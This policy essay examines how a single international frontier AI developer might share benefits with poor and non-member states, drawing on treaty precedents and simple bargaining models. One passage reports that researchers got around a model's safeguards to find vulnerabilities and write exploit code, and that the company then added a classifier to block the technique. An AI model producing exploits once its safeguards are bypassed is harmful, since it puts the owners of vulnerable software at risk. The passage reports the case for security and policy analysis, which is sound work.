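To describe a patient's symptoms to a model in Yoruba and hear its advice, a nurse in a rural Nigerian clinic needs a phone, electricity to charge it and an internet connection. More than 600 million people, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, have no electricity at home. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that only about a quarter of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with over 90 per cent in rich ones. For the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa, a basic smartphone can cost around a month's income.

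The model also has to understand the user's speech. Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026) cites a Gates Foundation report that the best speech-recognition software had an error rate below 6 per cent in English but above 60 per cent in Yoruba. At that rate, a better medical model would not help a Yoruba speaker, because it would misunderstand her question. Someone would first have to record and transcribe a great deal of Yoruba speech.

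The clinic also needs staff who can tell when the advice is wrong, and a health ministry that can choose, test and pay for the system. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, according to Guterres's report. A ministry that connects patient records to a model must also protect those records. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

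A country can benefit before it solves all of these problems for everyone. One connected clinic can serve several villages, and a national weather office can use a model to improve the forecasts it broadcasts by radio. But each use needs at least one place with power, a connection and competent staff, and access to the model does not fund any of these.

### Whether the market makes a fund unnecessary

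Some of a UN fund's money might buy subscriptions for people who would soon have used AI anyway, which would achieve little. AI companies offer free versions of their apps, the price of a given level of ability keeps falling, and anyone can download a good open model. OpenAI's researchers found that by May 2025, ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

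Fast growth from a very low base still leaves a gap. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about a quarter of working-age people in richer countries used AI, compared with about one in seven in the rest of the world. The second group includes India and Brazil, so the average for the poorest countries is probably lower. In Barbados, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI needed to spread faster in developing countries (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Microsoft would profit from that, but it also has better data on AI use than most governments.

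Guterres answered the objection by arguing that private investors expect too little return in tier 0 and tier 1 countries to build what is missing there. He also looked at whether other donors were filling the gap. A summit on AI in Africa had resolved to create a $60 billion fund, but many such funds were announced without an identified source of money. Even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

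The objection is therefore much stronger against paying for access to models than against paying for what the nurse lacks. Companies will give her a free chatbot because an extra user costs them little and may pay later, but there is little money to be made from transcribing Yoruba or training the staff of a rural clinic.

### If there were only one seller

The UN fund and the Chinese and American programmes were all designed for a world with many AI developers, on the assumption that somebody will keep supplying good models cheaply and that a country refused by one supplier can turn to another. With a sole developer, that would remain true only of models below the compute threshold.

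Guterres's report treats its tiers as a path that any country may follow. Reaching tier 4, the last, requires learning to train large models, so the ban would close it to everyone outside the sole developer. Poor countries would lose little in the next few years, since few of them are near tier 4, but they would be accepting a permanent limit on their AI capacity, while the fund promised only a minimum level.

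The rivalry between the United States and China, which helps poor countries, would also weaken. The US government is eager to sell American AI partly because Chinese models are cheap and widely available. If both countries became members of the sole developer, neither would need to win over a health ministry in Malawi with a free model or a cheap loan.

If a fund bought access from a monopoly developer, some of the money would go to the developer's owners. Suppose the fund paid $1 billion for access that cost $400 million to provide. Under Forethought's formula, $540 million of the $600 million profit would go to shareholders and $60 million to the reserve for all compliant states. Some donor governments would be shareholders, so they would get part of their aid back. If the developer sold access at cost, the same $1 billion would buy two and a half times as much.

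The redundancy objection would be weaker, because a monopoly has less reason to offer a generous free service. But companies could still sell models below the threshold, and these might be all the nurse needs. A fund should be free to buy from these companies, or it would become a subsidy for the developer's most expensive product.

### Turning a fund into a distribution channel

A sole developer would need a way to reach countries with little money and few specialists, and could use the UN fund or something like it. The network of 27 centres might provide staff and workplaces. Three features of the fund would have to change.

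#### Assured income

Voluntary contributions are a poor exchange for a ban, because the ban binds a country whether or not donors pay. They suit projects that ask nothing of their recipients. The developer's charter could instead give the fund a fixed share of revenue. On revenue of $135 billion, the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic used earlier, Guterres's 0.05 per cent would raise less than $70 million a year. Raising $1 billion would take a share of about 0.75 per cent.

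Countries would need much of the money early, because recording a language or training engineers takes years. Guterres describes how Gavi, the vaccine alliance, dealt with a similar problem. Donor governments made legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, the World Bank turned them into bonds, and investors supplied the cash at once. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. If the developer promised $1 billion a year for 15 years and investors accepted 4 per cent interest, the fund could raise about $11 billion immediately. Investors would probably want a higher rate from a new organisation that might be losing money, unless its member governments guaranteed the payments.

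#### An allocation rule

Guterres would fund proposals judged by independent panels, with priority for poorer countries. That works for a donor with a limited budget, but a country that had accepted the ban would want to know in advance what it was owed.

The UN's own categories would not be precise enough. Its lists of least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states together include 92 members, and one of the small island states is Singapore, which is richer than most donors. If the 92 split $3 billion equally over three years, each would receive about $11 million a year, less than half the flat payment from Forethought's reserve. In a country of 20 million people, that is 55 cents per person. At the price of Claude Fable 5, 55 cents would buy roughly 9,000 tokens of questions and 9,000 of answers a year, with nothing left for electricity or staff.

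The rule might start with an equal sum for every country in the lowest tiers, because Guterres expects the minimum to cost about the same everywhere at first. The fund could divide the rest in proportion to the number of people in poverty, which would give more to a country like Ethiopia than to a small island.

A payment based on need would penalize progress, since a country loses its claim when it reaches a higher tier. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, another of Guterres's models, instead releases money as countries meet agreed targets. But meeting targets takes administrators, and tier 0 countries have too few. A fund could pay the equal sum regardless of a country's tier or whether it meets targets, attach targets only to the rest, and reduce the rest gradually after a country moves up a tier.

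#### Votes for recipients

Guterres proposes a steering committee of donors, UN agencies and others, including representatives of the countries receiving money, but he does not say how many votes those representatives would have. The Global Fund is a clearer precedent. Its board has ten voting seats for donors and ten for recipient countries and civil society, and a decision needs two thirds of each group, so four members of either group can block it.

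Equal votes in the fund would still leave recipients weak if the developer's prices were set outside the fund. If the United States used its majority under Forethought's draft to double the price of access, the fund's money would buy half as much. Recipients would need a charter rule requiring the developer to sell to the fund at cost, and their own auditor to check that cost. They would also need a say in which languages the developer trains new models on.

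## Terms for states that do not join

A sole developer would also need terms for states that stay outside it, whether they cannot afford to invest or distrust the states that run it. Forethought's draft treaty sorts states into three groups. Members invest in the organisation and accept its rules. Non-members in good standing have "verifiably" not tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission, and have not attacked member countries. All other states are outside the rules.

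| | Member | Non-member in good standing | State outside the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Yes | May buy access to models that the organisation has opened to outsiders | None |
| AI-made products | May trade | May trade | Cut out of all AI-related trade |
| Profit | A share in proportion to investment, plus whatever compliant outsiders get | A share of the 10 per cent reserve | None |
| Promise not to use AI against its sovereignty | Yes | Yes | None |
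| "Newly-valuable resources" | A fair share | A fair share | None |
| Frontier chips | May buy | Not among its benefits | None |
| Votes | In proportion to equity | Unclear, since votes follow equity and the reserve is equity | None |

The chip rule is stricter than it looks because the draft defines frontier chips as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, or anything better. That covers most of the chips a modern AI data centre would buy, so a non-member that complied would struggle to run even small, permitted models on its own territory.

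### How much to give outsiders

Forethought wants outsiders to benefit because that is fairer and gives them less reason to steal the model weights or start a race. But outsiders already gain from the ban without contributing to it, since fewer dangerous training runs make everyone safer. Few states will join and contribute if outsiders also receive nearly as much as members, but outsiders who receive nothing have reason to build or steal a model of their own.

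Suppose 100 similar states could join a sole developer that costs $4 billion a year to run. Each would pay $40 million in dues and receive benefits worth $100 million, so joining would be worth a net $60 million. A secret programme would be worth $30 million to each state, after allowing for its costs and the risk of getting caught.

| Package for compliant outsiders | Best choice for a state that can join | Best choice for a state that cannot |
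|---|---|---|
| $70 million | Stay outside and comply | Comply |
| $45 million | Join | Comply |
| $10 million | Join | Run a secret programme |

With the largest package, states would start to leave. If 50 left, the remaining 50 would each have to pay $80 million, and membership would be worth only $20 million, less than a secret programme. The smallest package works only if every state can afford the dues and the members accept every applicant. The package therefore has to be worth between $30 million and $60 million. A state with a strong AI industry might value its own programme at more than $60 million, and then no package in that range would satisfy it.

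Penalties reduce what members must offer outsiders to get them to comply. If exclusion from trade cut the value of a secret programme to $5 million, outsiders would still comply if members offered them only $10 million. Harsh exclusion protects the ban, but it also lets members offer less to states that have done nothing wrong.

Forethought's terms are fairly generous to small outsiders. If the project made the $100 billion profit used earlier, a compliant country of 20 million people would receive about $38 million a year without investing anything. If it bought 0.1 per cent of a $1 trillion project, it would pay about $1.1 billion and earn another $100 million a year, a return it might get elsewhere. A seat on the board would require more than 1 per cent of the investment, or over $10 billion. The main advantage of membership for a country this size would be the right to buy chips.

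### How other schemes treat outsiders

Hausenloy and colleagues' MAGIC proposal reserves the benefits for signatories and offers other states no intermediate status. It would deny non-signatories chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment. To make this less harsh, Hausenloy and colleagues want an early and credible commitment that every nation can take part. A state could join the moratorium without access to MAGIC's internal research, and the paper sets no dues, so joining might cost a small country little.

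The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also reserves benefits for states that join its proposed agreement, which would halt work on superintelligence. Members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for socially beneficial applications, and richer members would help poorer ones with technical assistance and costs. Outsiders would get no chips and could not sell AI services to members. MIRI argues that even harmless outsiders are a burden, because members have to monitor them and researchers and companies may move to those states to escape the rules. Free-riding would cost MIRI's coalition less than it would cost a sole developer, however, because the coalition would have no frontier laboratory to fund.

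*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which participating countries would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that met an international agency's safeguards on frontier training. A state that failed could fix the problems and ask for a new assessment. Belfield models this on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states without international safeguards. He thinks a small group of countries could run the scheme because so few make the chips, and that withholding new chips would soon hurt because old ones quickly become obsolete. He also expects some smuggling, and resentment from large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

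A sole developer could not adopt the Secure Chips Agreement in full, because the agreement would let certified states keep training frontier models. But the developer could borrow the idea of selling inspected chips to non-member states that comply.

Intelsat made the least distinction between members and outsiders. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) promised equal rates to "all applicants", without limiting them to members. Outsiders could not free-ride because they paid for what they used, and members had a reason to invest because they received returns, votes and contracts. A sole AI developer could not be as open, because outsiders could use its service to copy its models.

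The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a well-known treaty that penalises states that do not join. Its *Article 4* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat) required parties to ban imports of the first group of controlled chemicals from non-parties from 1 January 1990. Later paragraphs extended the bans to other chemicals. A non-party was exempt if a meeting of the parties found that it was keeping to the protocol's limits and had supplied data to prove it. This exemption is similar to Forethought's idea of good standing.

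Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol, but probably not only because of the trade bans. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell.

The protocol's bans were also easier to enforce than a ban on AI-related trade would be, because customs officers can test a canister for a banned chemical. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's list of decisions shows that the parties considered restricting goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. They never imposed such a ban. Forethought's exclusion would need that kind of ban, because a drug or a car designed with AI looks like any other. Within a few years, members might export little that AI had not helped to make. MIRI's import ban covers only AI services, which are a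 much clearer category.

### Judging good standing

Under Forethought's draft treaty, members would decide by a two-thirds vote whether a non-member state was in good standing. The draft does not explain how a state would learn of an accusation, answer it, appeal or regain good standing.

The best evidence of illegal training would come from chips and electricity. At the speed used earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a run at Forethought's threshold lasting 90 days (7.8 million seconds) would need:

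10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 320,000 chips

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two of MIRI's leaders, puts the price of 16 such chips at around $500,000. At that price, 320,000 would cost $10 billion. With cooling, they would draw roughly 450 megawatts, about the output of a mid-sized power station. Satellites and grid records would probably reveal such a site. A run at MAGIC's threshold of 10^24 would need only about 320 chips, which would fit in an ordinary warehouse, so accusers would have to rely on sales records and informants.

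Forethought's definition would cause disputes even when the evidence was clear. Its test is whether countries have "themselves" tried to train a forbidden model, so it is unclear whether a government would be responsible for a company's secret training run. The definition also rules out "other aggressive action" against members without saying what that means, so a border clash unrelated to AI might count.

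The two-thirds vote may also be a weaker safeguard than it appears. If companies and individuals, whose shares carry no votes, bought all 23 per cent of the shares for sale, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 per cent. It would then have 67.5 per cent of the votes and could decide alone which states were in good standing. Forethought's summary of the plan also requires agreement from two thirds of the founding members, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

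Whether non-members start in good standing matters as much as the majority needed to change their status. If a state needed two thirds of the votes to gain good standing, the United States could deny it to any country by voting no. It would be fairer to presume that every non-member is in good standing until members vote otherwise.

The draft in *If Anyone Builds It* has some of the missing steps, though it applies them to disputes between members. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A council of 15 states with one vote each can then order an inspection by simple majority, and the accused state must admit inspectors within 24 hours.

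Suppose grid records suggested that a non-member state classed as compliant was hiding a 300-megawatt data centre. The developer would send that state's government the evidence, allow five days for a reply, and then ask to visit. Members could stop any chip shipments immediately, because a state can stockpile chips, but hospitals there would keep their API access. An independent panel would decide whether there had been a breach, and members would vote only on the penalty. If the site turned out to be something else, such as an aluminium smelter, shipments would resume that day.

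A state suspended for breaking the rules would need to know how to regain its standing. *If Anyone Builds It* would require members that seize chips or sabotage a project to publish the conditions on which they will stop. A suspension could likewise end once inspectors certified that the training had stopped and the state had given up the chips. It should also lapse after a year unless members renewed it by a two-thirds vote. If restoring a state required a two-thirds vote, one large member could block its return indefinitely.

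### People in an excluded state

Exclusion would punish a whole country for something that most of its people might not know about. If Kenya lost its good standing, the Nairobi firm's clinics would lose their X-ray reader, and patients could lose access to medicines that the developer had designed. The government might still keep its hidden computers running. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea as an example of how countries can respond to a state that pursues dangerous technology. Those sanctions may have deterred other states, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

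Read literally, Forethought's draft also withdraws the promise not to use AI to violate a state's sovereignty or persecute people. Members should make that promise to everyone, because a government's illegal training run does not justify persecuting its citizens.

The charter could exempt some goods and services from every suspension. Medicines, vaccines, disaster warnings and security updates for software already in use would help very little with a forbidden training run. Clinics could also keep access to a restricted model if their requests were logged. In 2022 the UN Security Council adopted a similar standing exemption, which allows humanitarian aid despite its asset freezes. The privatisation of Intelsat offers another precedent. ITSO (2025) lists service to "lifeline connectivity customers", broadly the poor or isolated countries that depend on the satellites, among the principles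 that the private company must respect. If the developer listed its own lifeline users in advance, they would not have to apply for help during a dispute.

A government could divert these supplies, so aid agencies might have to deliver them. Exemptions would also reduce the penalty for cheating. If the exemptions were worth $5 million to a state in the earlier example, a secret programme would be worth $35 million instead of $30 million, which is still less than the $45 million package.

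### The coercion objection

Members could use the power to exclude a state for purposes other than enforcing the ban. Suppose a compliant outsider runs its hospitals, ports and tax office on the developer's API, and a leading member wants a military base there. The member's diplomat mentions that the board will soon review the country's standing. The country has broken no rule, but it cannot switch to another frontier supplier, train its own model or buy the chips to run a good older model. If excluded, it would also lose much of its foreign trade. Staying outside the organisation does not protect it, because the ban and the penalties apply even to states that never agreed to them.

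GovAI adds that powerful states could create this leverage deliberately, by restricting trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market and then offering to ease the restrictions in return for concessions. To a poor country, a ban on training followed by an offer of API access might look like this, even if the members wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

The US government already has some power to cut off foreign access to AI models, and used it to suspend Europeans' access to Mythos. But those customers had alternatives, so a sole developer's customers would need stronger protections than a company's do.

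One protection is a closed list of grounds for suspension. The list might include training above the threshold, helping someone else do so, stealing weights and obstructing inspectors. A trade dispute or an unwelcome vote at the United Nations would not qualify. The drawback is that the developer might have to keep serving a government that had invaded its neighbour. Members could still impose their own sanctions on the invader, but many would want to cut off its AI too.

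The list would achieve little if members also judged the facts, so an independent panel would have to judge them. Intelsat's standing panel of experts is a small precedent. It chose its own chairman by secret ballot, according to the text published by JAXA, Japan's space agency. A sole developer's panel would also need access to members' intelligence and the power to open cases itself, since members might otherwise pursue an opponent's breach and ignore an ally's. If a member tied its vote to an unrelated demand, the panel could disregard the vote. But a private threat leaves no record, and a government that depends on the developer may prefer to give in quietly.

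Making outsiders less dependent on members would protect them even when the panel failed. Members could let each compliant state buy about 1,000 H100-class chips, for around $31 million, and inspect how it used them. The state's ministries could then run good open models at home during a dispute. The risk to the ban would be small under Forethought's threshold, which a cluster that size would need about 79 years to reach, but the cluster could reach MAGIC's much lower threshold in 29 days.

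## Whether promised benefits would be delivered

Price schedules, appeal panels and a right to buy chips protect a state only while the sole developer honours them. A state would give up its frontier programme at the start and receive the benefits over decades, so it would have to judge whether the developer would still deliver them once the state could no longer retaliate.

### How the bargain weakens after signing

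Suppose a state with 2,000 AI engineers and a large data centre gives up its frontier programme in return for benefits. In the first year under the treaty, the programme is idle but intact. If the developer stopped delivering the benefits, the state could resume training within weeks, which would break the monopoly and perhaps restart the race.

Over the next few years, the engineers would take other jobs, some of them with the developer, and those who stayed would fall behind because the developer keeps its new methods secret. The data centre would switch to permitted work, and its chips would age. After five years, a restart might take a long time and cost billions. The payments would cost the developer as much as ever, but it would have much less to fear from stopping them.

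Suppose the payments cost the developer 10 a year and it discounts future costs by a tenth a year, so stopping them for good would save it 100. Suppose also that the state's retaliation would cost the developer 200 if it defaulted in the first year, and a quarter less for each year it waited. The developer would pay for three years and default in the fourth, when retaliation would cost it only 84. The state would receive payments worth 27 in total. If it could get 50 by refusing the treaty, it should refuse, even if the people who signed for the developer sincerely meant to pay.

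Economists call a promise time-inconsistent if it is worth making but no longer worth keeping once the other side has acted on it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using patents as one example. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage research, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if everyone could copy it. Governments keep the promise partly because courts enforce patents and partly because they want more inventions. A sole developer would have less of the second incentive, because it would want each state to give up its frontier programme only once.

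No court can reliably force states to keep their promises to each other. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that states may fight even when both would prefer a settlement, because the side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. He noted that the problem is especially hard when the states are negotiating over a source of power, such as strategic territory. A frontier AI programme is also a source of power. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargains break down when power shifts so fast that the rising side cannot compensate the other in time. His argument suggests that a state should be compensated early or disarm slowly.

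The developer could keep its promises for longer because it would deal with nearly 200 states, and cheating one would warn the rest. That warning would matter less once they had all closed their AI programmes. Some states also have leverage that does not depend on having a programme. Forethought expects that countries essential to chip production could threaten to withhold lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, or to supply China instead. The Netherlands, home of the leading maker of these machines, would therefore be in a stronger position than France after giving up its programme.

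Better algorithms could also help renouncing states secure the promised benefits. As algorithms improve, a state needs less computing power to build a model of a given ability, so it might find it easier to build something dangerous even as it fell further behind the frontier. That risk would give the developer an unpleasant reason to keep providing them.

### What an uncertain promise is worth

A simpler model shows how much reliability matters. The state receives a benefit b each year. The first payment is certain, and each later one arrives with probability p if the previous one did. Once the payments stop, they never resume. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of receiving 1 next year. The promise is then worth:

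b + bδp + bδ²p² + … = b ÷ (1 − δp)

With b = 10 and δ = 0.9, a completely reliable promise is worth 100. If p is 0.9, it is worth 53, and if p is 0.8, it is worth only 36. Suppose the state's outside option, what it could expect if it refused, is worth 50. Renouncing pays only if:

10 ÷ (1 − 0.9p) ≥ 50, so p ≥ 0.89

The state can therefore accept a default risk of about 11 per cent a year. But for each payment to arrive, the developer's board must approve it, the company that runs the models must carry it out, and the host state, where the computers are, must allow it. If each does its part with a probability of 0.95, and their decisions are independent, p is 0.95³, or about 0.86. The promise is then worth 44, and the state should refuse.

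The model holds p constant, but the earlier example suggests that it could fall as the state's programme decays. It could also rise if paying became routine and the developer's staff, suppliers and customers came to rely on the arrangement. Intelsat kept sharing service and returns with its members for decades, which is some evidence for this more hopeful view.

### The American order of June 2026

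On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the letter containing it gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

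A briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had used the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), older and weaker models could do the same, though the company had a great deal of money at stake in the dispute. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

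American customers got access back first. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners", which Anthropic describes as a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) puts the interruption at 18 days. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating access for other members of Project Glasswing, including foreign ones. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey note that the programme had opened to NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency only ten days before the order.

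In his letter, Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments to the government, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

In the model, if access is worth 10 a year, a government that is cut off for 18 days loses only about 0.5. But if the episode led the government to lower its estimate of p from 0.95 to 0.9, the value of promised future access would fall from 69 to 53. *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026) reported alarm in foreign capitals about relying on American AI within days of the order.

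### Britain's testing institute

The second case concerns Britain, a close ally of the United States. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting Britain's AI Security Institute test it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But the institute did test GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White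 House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he did not list the others and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Britain had lobbied for weeks, and Narayan credited a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Malawi could not count on being able to bring the developers together in this way.

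### What the two episodes imply for a treaty body

A host state can evidently interrupt a developer's service within hours, even when the developer wants to continue, and for reasons that foreign users cannot check. Wingrove and Metz report that Anthropic had spent months in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Their reporting does not show that the dispute caused the order, but a government in Nairobi or Paris could not rule it out.

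The order also applied to the developer's own staff. A sole developer would recruit from many countries, and a similar order could deny its foreign engineers access to their own models. The contractors in Forethought's design would remain subject to the laws of their home state, even if the organisation had diplomatic immunity.

Foreign users had some accidental protection in June. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so the order also cut off American businesses, which wanted the models back. A sole developer would probably check its users' identities to enforce access tiers and prevent copying, and those checks would let a host state exclude foreigners without inconveniencing its own citizens.

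However, neither episode involved a broken treaty. The United States had never promised foreigners access to Claude or promised Britain early copies of new models. Under a treaty, other members could treat an interruption as a breach, vote against the host state or withhold money and equipment. They would also have a say in the safety rules, so the host state would have less reason to act alone. The two cases show what a host state can do and how quickly, but they provide very little evidence of how often it would break a formal commitment to its allies.

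Treaties do not always restrain host states. The 1947 agreement on the United Nations headquarters obliges the United States to admit people the UN has invited, but in 1988 it refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, citing terrorism. The General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva in response, but a sole AI developer could not move a data centre as easily.

A treaty would also have to let the developer suspend a model in a real emergency, such as a failure of its safeguards. Suspensions could apply to all countries equally, which would make it harder to disguise a political decision as a safety measure.

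Distrust reduces the value of access even when nobody interrupts it. India's national cyber agency, CERT-In, recently gained access to Mythos, but it runs only small experiments because Mythos is hosted on servers the agency does not control, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. The agency is wary of exposing data about critical infrastructure. In the formal model, such a state would receive less than the full b every year, however high p was.

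### Three older promises

COVAX, the scheme for supplying Covid-19 vaccines to poorer countries, planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but delivered fewer than half of them by then. It had relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which received $300 million in advance to expand production. When infections in India surged in the spring of 2021, the Indian government effectively halted vaccine exports, and shipments to COVAX resumed only in November. COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses by the time it closed at the end of 2023, but many arrived after the worst waves of the disease.

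The advance payment did not help because the obstacle was the host state's export policy, not the manufacturer's willingness to supply. India's reasons were understandable, and a host state in an AI emergency might have equally good ones. COVAX is weaker evidence about time inconsistency because the recipients had not closed vaccine programmes in return.

The Agreed Framework of 1994 was closer to the bargain a sole developer would offer. North Korea froze its plutonium reactors. In return, the United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was running. The oil often came late, and workers poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002. That October, American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium. The oil stopped, and North Korea expelled the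 inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The United States would not deliver the promised reactors' key nuclear components until inspectors had accounted for North Korea's past activities, and North Korea kept its old reactor and about 8,000 spent fuel rods in the country. The plutonium freeze lasted eight years, which was a real achievement. But keeping the old reactor and the rods, which had made North Korea willing to sign, also let it resume plutonium production within months of the freeze ending.

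Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union and had sent them all to Russia by mid-1996. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The memorandum provided for consultations if questions arose about the commitments, but Russia refused to take part when Ukraine asked for them in 2014. Britain and the United States sent weapons and money after the invasion, though the memorandum did not oblige them to defend Ukraine.

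Ukraine received the benefits that were due while the warheads were leaving, including reactor fuel from Russia and American money for dismantling. But Russia broke its open-ended promise, which it had to keep after Ukraine was disarmed. The comparison is imperfect because Russia had kept the launch codes. Ukraine might have struggled to use the weapons, so its alternative to a deal was probably worth less than the size of its arsenal suggests.

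### What a remedy has to achieve

A renouncing state can protect itself by collecting more of the payment early, making the developer lose more if it defaults, or keeping a fallback. The table shows the effect of each on the state with an outside option worth 50, starting from an unreliable promise with p = 0.8. The fallback is a reserve programme that costs 1 a year to maintain and is worth 30 if the payments stop.

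| Arrangement | Value to the state |
|---|---|
| Yearly payments alone | 36 |
| Yearly payments, plus 15 in advance | 51 |
| Yearly payments, with a penalty that raises p to 0.9 | 53 |
| Yearly payments, with a reserve programme | 51 |

The last figure comes from an extended formula, in which c is the yearly cost of the reserve and R is its value when the payments stop:

value = (b − c + δ(1 − p)R) ÷ (1 − δp)

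Each arrangement just makes the treaty worth signing. However, the calculation assumes that the remedies work.

### Endowments and shares

Members could pay into an endowment, a fund that invests its capital and pays out the income. Replacing Forethought's reserve for compliant states, at $10 billion a year, would take an endowment of $250 billion earning 4 per cent. That is a quarter of the cost of a $1 trillion training run, and members would have to raise it before the developer had made a profit. A partial endowment would cost much less. The 15 in the table is a year and a half of payments, or $15 billion for the whole reserve.

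The endowment would have to be held somewhere, and the government there could freeze it. In 2021, after the Taliban took power, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held in New York. Several financial centres could each hold part of the endowment, so that no single government could block it all. A state could also take the money and restart its AI programme. If trustees could stop payments to prevent this, the state would depend on their judgement. An endowment also cannot guarantee access to models, because it only provides money to buy access at a price the developer sets.

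Dividends from the developer would be harder to withhold from one state than aid, because a dividend normally goes to every holder of the same class of share. A board that wanted to punish Brazil would have to stop paying Germany too. But a majority could keep dividends low for everyone by spending the profit on larger training runs. Under Forethought's draft, the United States could apparently do this alone, as with the price of access. The free shares reserved for compliant states are even less secure, because a vote on a state's good standing could end them.

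The draft treaty is also an interim arrangement, which members would replace with definitive terms within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Renouncing states would therefore have to renegotiate after most of their programmes had decayed, with an organisation that owned the most powerful technology in the world. The original Intelsat's renegotiation reduced the American vote, which is encouraging, but by then other countries were increasingly able to launch their own satellites. A charter could require the definitive terms to be no worse for any renouncing state than the interim ones unless that state agreed.

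### Shared control of weights and computers

Forethought's plan to divide control of the weights among the nine founders could use secret sharing, a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 for splitting an encryption key. Each founder would hold one part of the key. Any six parts would rebuild it, but five would reveal nothing about it. If the United States seized the encrypted files, it would still need the parts held by five other founders to decrypt them.

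Encryption protects the weights least when the model is in use, because the computers must decrypt them to answer a request. Special chips can keep the decrypted weights out of reach of the data centre's staff, but members would then have to trust the chipmakers, most likely American companies. Splitting the key also gives founders only the power to block actions. Four of them could refuse to unlock a new model, but none could use its part of the key to obtain service for a state the developer had abandoned. Non-founders would hold no part of the key.

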